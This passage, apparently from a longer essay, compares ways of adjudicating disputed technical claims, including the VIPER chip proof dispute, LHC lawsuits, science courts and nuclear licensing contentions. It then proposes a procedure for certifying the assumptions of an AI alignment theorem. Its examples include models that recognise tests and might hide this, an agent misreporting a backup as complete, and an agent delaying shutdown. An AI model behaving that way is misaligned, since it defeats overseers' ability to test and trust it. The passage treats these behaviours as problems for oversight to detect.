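Nobody had found a fault in the design of the VIPER chip. In 1991 a minister told Parliament that "there is debate among theoreticians" about whether VIPER was proved, and that its makers had tested it more rigorously than any competing chip (Hansard, 1991). More testing could not have ended the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about what counts as a proof.

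In *Proof and the computer*, MacKenzie (1996) explains that logicians use "proof" to mean a chain of formulas in which every step follows a fixed rule, while most mathematicians use it to mean an argument rigorous enough to convince other experts. Martyn Thomas, who ran a software company, defended VIPER using the mathematicians' definition and pointed out that most of mathematics is unproved under the logicians' definition. Only the top row of the table meets the logicians' definition.

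In April 1991, while the lawsuit was pending, the ministry settled the question for its own purposes. In its new standard for safety-critical software, it defined "Formal Proof" and "Rigorous Argument" separately and preferred formal proof. If Charter's licence had included those definitions and the table above, the company would have known what it was buying, and no judge would have been needed to decide what "proof" means.

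MacKenzie and two colleagues predicted in 1987 that a court would have to rule on what a proof is. MacKenzie expected later disputes to concern the rules of logic used inside formal proofs. A certificate that names the proof assistant and the permitted axioms would leave little room for such disputes, but people could still easily disagree about whether the assumptions are true of the system.

### Physics before a judge

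Opponents of CERN's Large Hadron Collider went to court several times to stop it, but no court weighed the physics. Treaties protect CERN from lawsuits in Switzerland and France. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency request by email, without giving reasons. In Hawaii, Judge Helen Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but dismissed the suit because the American government's part in the project was too small to give her jurisdiction. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010. Germany's constitutional court rejected a complaint the same year, ruling that a general distrust of physics is not a coherent reason to expect a disaster, however large.

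In *The Black Hole Case*, the law professor Eric Johnson asks what a judge could have done if one of these suits had gone ahead. Few judges could check the calculations, so they would have to rely on experts, and the usual American criteria for expert evidence don't help. One criterion is whether the expert's theory can be tested, but testing it here would mean running the experiment the plaintiffs wanted to stop. Another is whether specialists generally accept the theory. Particle physicists did accept that the collider was safe, but the plaintiffs' complaint was that these physicists had misjudged the risk of their own project.

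Weighing costs against benefits fails too, because the same physics gives different answers depending on whose lives the judge counts. The usual formula multiplies the probability of an accident by the loss it would cause. Johnson values a life at $5 million, so the loss of six billion people comes to $30 quadrillion. Counting everyone who might live in the next five billion years raises the loss to about $3.9 septillion. For a risk of one in a trillion, the first figure gives an expected loss of $30,000 and the second about $3.9 trillion. American law generally allows no damages for death itself, so if everyone died instantly, the loss might be zero.

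A judge could also refuse to take the risk. In 1946 an American appeals court considered a coal mine that might cause a landslide onto a railway. The odds were against a slide hitting a train, but the judges ruled for the railway and wrote, "A court of equity will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". Johnson warns that if this rule were applied to science, anyone could stop any experiment too complicated for a judge to follow.

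Johnson's own proposal is that judges should examine the scientists and their methods, which courts are used to doing. A judge would ask four things:

- Is the underlying theory so new, or changing so fast, that it may be wrong?
- How likely are mistakes in the particular calculations?
- Could group loyalty have kept people from seeing or mentioning a problem?
- Do the people giving the assurance gain if others believe it?

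CERN does badly on this list, in large part because its safety reviewers had the ties described earlier. Johnson still thought a disaster was very unlikely, and he left the final question to a court.

These questions help a judge decide how far to trust an assurance, but they can't show whether it is true, because a true assumption and a false one could easily get the same score. Some of the evidence is also thin. For example, Johnson cites a joke that CERN's John Ellis made to an audience while holding a laser pointer as a sign of pressure on dissenters. Almost any alignment theorem would also do badly on the list, because the theory is new and the few people who understand it often work for AI developers. A certifier could still use the list to decide which claims need an outside check.

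Unlike most scientific panels, courts can make people hand over documents and answer questions under oath. A body that rules on a laboratory's assumptions would need a similar power.

### The science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed a court of scientists for questions of fact that matter to public policy. A presidential task force he led published a detailed design in 1976. Each side's advocate would list the factual claims its case depended on. The other side would accept or challenge each one, and a mediator would try to narrow the disagreements. The advocates would then argue the remaining claims in public and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields. The panel would publish its findings of fact but would not recommend a policy.

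No government ever held a full trial of a science court. Critics such as the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly, and some scientists disliked turning researchers into advocates. In the late 1970s the governor of Minnesota tried to use a science court to consider the health effects of a disputed high-voltage power line across farmland, but the two sides never agreed on terms. Many farmers also objected that the line was unnecessary and that their land was bearing the burden for distant cities, and a panel of scientists could not have ruled on those objections.

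There was also little reason for both sides to take part, because a side that expects to win politically has nothing to gain from a scientific verdict. A halt gives the laboratory a reason, since it can't restart without some finding in its favour. Opponents who want the halt to be permanent still lack one, so a procedure has to be able to continue without them.

Kantrowitz's exchange of claims is worth keeping even without the court. When two sides have to accept or challenge specific statements, they often find that they agree on most of them, and outsiders can see from the published list which ones are still disputed.

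### Experts questioned together

In most trials each side calls its own experts on different days, and lawyers question them separately. Australian tribunals developed an alternative that lawyers call the "hot tub". The experts first meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they disagree on and why. They then give evidence side by side. The judge goes through the disagreements one at a time, asks each expert the same question, and lets them question each other. English court rules have allowed this since 2013.

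The method makes it harder for an expert to avoid a point, because another expert in the subject is present. It also exposes false disagreements. If one expert says a system's error is tiny and the other says it is enormous, joint questioning may quickly show that the first means the average error and the second means the largest.

Many judges who have used the method like it, but that is weak evidence that it leads to more correct decisions. The legal scholar Gary Edmond has argued that there is little reason to expect partisan experts to become impartial because they sit together. A fluent, confident expert may also do better in open discussion than a careful one. For an alignment dispute, the written joint statement is probably more useful than the discussion, since other specialists can check it afterwards.

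### Admitting only specific objections

When a company applies for a licence to build or run an American nuclear plant, opponents can ask for a hearing before a licensing board, which usually has one lawyer and two scientists or engineers. The board hears only specific objections, called contentions. For each one, objectors have to identify the part of the application they dispute, support the objection with facts or expert opinion, and show that it could affect the decision.

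An objection to an alignment theorem that said only "the system might deceive its overseers" would fail these rules. This one would pass: "The laboratory's evidence for assumption 7 is a set of 1,000 tests. The logs show that the model recognised 400 of them as tests. It failed 12 of the other 600, which is 2%, and the theorem allows only 1%." The laboratory can answer that objection, and a board can rule on it.

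The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules in 1989, after boards had spent time on vague complaints. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, challenged the change in court and lost. Its strongest complaint was that objectors unfairly have to support a contention before they gain the right to see the applicant's internal documents. An outsider challenging an AI laboratory would be worse off, since almost all the relevant evidence is inside the company. A certifier who adopts the strict rule should therefore let qualified objectors see the laboratory's evidence before requiring them to support a contention.

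Strict rules don't guarantee a short hearing. When the US government applied to bury nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, licensing boards admitted nearly 300 contentions in 2009. These were still unresolved when the proceeding stopped in 2011, after the government had turned against the project.

### Adversarial collaboration

Researchers who disagree can also run an adversarial collaboration, in which they write down each side's predictions, agree on an experiment that could prove one of them wrong, and publish the result jointly. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the method.

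In one large example, supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed on their predictions in advance, and neutral laboratories tested them on 256 people. The results, published in 2025, contradicted some predictions of each theory. Neither camp gave up its theory, but outsiders could see which predictions had failed, and neither camp could deny having made them.

The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, tried the method on AI risk and published the results in 2024. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and had them read each other's arguments and discuss them for eight weeks. At the start, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 25% among the worried participants and 0.1% among the sceptics. At the end, the medians were 20% and 0.12%, still more than 160 times apart.

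Both groups thought that very powerful AI would probably exist by 2100, with median estimates of about 90%. Their medians were also close when the question covered a thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes, at 40% for the worried group and 30% for the sceptics. They disagreed mainly about how soon such things could happen and how much evidence an unprecedented claim needs. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer, but they expected even the best of these to close only a small part of the gap.

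This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that discussion will produce consensus before a resumption decision. But a dispute over one assumption of a theorem is much narrower than a question about the fate of humanity by 2100, and a measurement can settle some such disputes. The certifier also doesn't need either side to change its mind, as long as both agree beforehand what result would count against their position.

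### Disputes that a test can settle

A test can settle a dispute over an assumption only if both sides agree on what the assumption means and someone can get the result in time. For example, the assumption that overseers make the wrong choice in at most one of every twenty decisions becomes testable once the parties agree on what a wrong choice is and which decisions to count. Two teams can then give the overseers a sample of decisions with known answers and count the mistakes.

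Disputes over definitions need a ruling. VIPER's designers and critics agreed on which steps someone had checked but disagreed on whether to call the result a proof, and more tests would not have settled that. Similarly, engineers can measure how often an AI system delays a shutdown by ten seconds to save its work, but someone has to rule on whether the delay counts as resisting.

Questions of value also need a ruling, but a different body should make it. A panel of scientists may be able to estimate that a system has a 1% chance of failing in its first year, but the governments that ordered the halt should decide whether that risk is acceptable. They should set the limit before they see the estimate, because otherwise they may choose one that the laboratory has already met.

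The hardest disputes are about facts that nobody can test in time, such as whether the next system's capabilities will jump suddenly. A panel cannot settle these by ruling or vote, but it can publish a range of probabilities and say who has the burden of proof. Governments halted training because nobody had shown it to be safe, so after the halt the burden should fall on the laboratory.

### A procedure

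A workable procedure would combine the parts of these methods that have held up. It would start with the assumption register, which would have done for the laboratory's theorem what the table of four links could have done for VIPER. The lead certifier from the last section would run the procedure, and a panel would make the rulings.

1. **Register.** The laboratory fills in the register as described earlier, and adds for each assumption what the theorem would still prove without it.
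2. **Challenge.** Qualified objectors see the evidence and may challenge any entry. They have to say what is wrong with it and how that affects the conclusion. The certifier pays someone to examine the entries that nobody challenges.
3. **Joint statement.** Experts from both sides write down what they agree on and divide each disagreement into questions of fact, definition and value.
4. **Rulings.** The panel rules on the definitions, and the governments set the acceptable level of risk.
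5. **Test.** The two sides agree on a test for each question of fact, including which results would count as a pass, a fail or no result. The certifier publishes this before anyone runs the test. If the two sides can't agree within a set time, the panel chooses the test.
6. **Replication.** Two teams run the test separately, at least one of them with no ties to the laboratory.
7. **Finding.** The panel marks the entry "established", "refuted" or "not established" and publishes its reasons, along with any dissent.
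8. **Expiry.** Each finding lapses on a fixed date, and certain events reopen it sooner.

The panel needs a third verdict, "not established", for inconclusive tests. If it could only rule an assumption true or false, it might treat a lack of evidence against the assumption as evidence for it.

A dissent should name the observation that would prove the majority wrong. Suppose two of five panel members think the overseers will become careless after a few months. Their dissent could propose measuring the overseers' error rate every month and reopening the finding if it exceeds 5%. The people running the system would then know what to watch for.

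A finding should be reopened after further training, a change to the code around the model or a confirmed failure in use. It should also be reopened when conditions outside the system change. For example, a finding that overseers can judge the system's proposals may stop being true when the system moves from office work to biology, even if nobody has altered the system.

### The procedure applied to ε

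Nayebi's theorem about imperfect training shows how this would work. In the earlier example, the agent's learned score could differ from the intended score by at most 0.002 points, the limit on ε.

The laboratory writes in the register, "In every situation the agent can meet, the learned score is within 0.002 of the intended score." Its evidence is a very small average error over a million situations kept out of training. An objector replies that the theorem needs a limit on the largest error, and that the data include almost no cases in which a shutdown order arrives while other agents are relying on this one. The certifier admits the challenge because it is specific and affects the conclusion.

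In the joint statement, both sides agree that the average error is small and that the theorem depends on the largest error, but they still disagree about whether large errors exist. They also find a problem with the intended score, which depends partly on whether everything the agent says is true.

Suppose the agent reports "the backup is complete" after copying all but three unimportant files. One expert counts the sentence as true and the other as false. Truthfulness scores +1 or −1 and has a weight of 8, so the experts' intended scores differ by 16 points, 8,000 times the permitted error. Measurements of ε are meaningless until the panel rules on such sentences. Because the theorem covers every situation, the panel would need a rule that classifies every sentence the agent might produce, not just a ruling on this one.

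The laboratory would probably do better to withdraw the claim about truthfulness and look for a theorem that covers only deference, since an observer can see whether the agent waited for a reply. The new theorem would need its own proof, and the certificate could no longer cover truthfulness.

For deference alone, the parties can agree on a test. This part of the score has a weight of 16, so a total error of 0.002 allows an error of only 0.000125 on a scale from −1 to 1. Two teams, one of them chosen by the objectors, get a copy of the network that computes the learned score. They have six weeks and a fixed amount of computing power to search for any situation in which the error exceeds this limit. The parties choose a deliberate search because random sampling could easily miss rare errors. If one situation in ten million has a serious error, a million random samples have only about a 10%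 chance of including one.

If either team finds such a situation, the other can recompute the score and confirm it within minutes, and the entry is refuted whatever the panel thinks of the laboratory. Refutation is likely, since researchers often find inputs on which learned scoring networks are badly wrong, and the limit is very strict. If neither team finds one, the entry still isn't established, because the assumption covers every situation and the teams tried only some. For a better finding, the laboratory would have to prove a limit on the error for a stated range of situations and keep the agent within that range.

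Another entry would cover ε_ctrl, which measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible strategy for the learned score. An agent trained on a score may end up pursuing something else, so the teams have to test the agent itself, and it may recognise the tests. Before they start, the parties agree on how to detect this. They also agree that a failure always counts, but that a pass will count as no result if recognition affects the agent's choices in more than 5% of the tests. Judging by the audit described earlier, a failure is the only result that would count for a model like Claude Mythos 5.2.

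With present methods, the procedure would probably either refute ε or fail to establish it. That might take only a couple of months, and the laboratory would learn which part of its argument to replace.

### Delay, capture and pressure

One panel would take 80 weeks to hear forty disputed entries at two weeks each, and four panels working at once would take 20. The certifier can save more time by starting with the entry that looks most likely to fail, because the theorem can't support restarting training if any essential assumption is refuted. Objectors might still try to stall by filing challenge after challenge. A closing date would limit this, with an exception for evidence nobody could have had earlier.

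Delay can also favour the richer side. A laboratory can afford lawyers and experts for years, while Charter's suit over VIPER ended when the company ran out of money. A public fund should therefore pay the reasonable costs of objectors whose challenges are admitted, and nobody should have to put up £75,000 before being heard.

The laboratories would appear before panels repeatedly, so panel members might come to share their outlook or hope to work for them. Choosing members by lot from an approved list for each case would weaken those ties, though it can't remove them in a field this small. A panel could also be biased against the laboratories, if its members believe that no AI system should ever be trained again and reject every assumption regardless of the evidence. Published reasons and independent replication would help outsiders notice either kind of bias.

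The agreed rule about tests the model recognises may be the easiest part of the procedure to defeat. It depends on detecting when the model knows it is being tested, which a more capable model might hide. If the parties have no detection method that both trust, they should treat every pass as inconclusive. That could leave some safe systems without a certificate for a long time, and the laboratory would reasonably complain.

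Pressure to give an answer would be greatest near the end, when an expensive data centre is idle and only one finding is unresolved. The engineers who warned against launching *Challenger* faced that kind of pressure. NASA officials objected to their advice, and managers at their own company, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, overruled them. One of the engineers, Roger Boisjoly, later testified that they had been asked to prove the launch was unsafe, when normally somebody had to prove it was safe.

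Publishing the test and the burden of proof in advance makes such a reversal easier to see, but a determined government could still ignore the finding. The panel should therefore rule only on the register's entries and leave the decision about training to officials. If officials restart training while an essential entry is marked "not established", they should have to say so publicly, give their reasons and sign the decision themselves.
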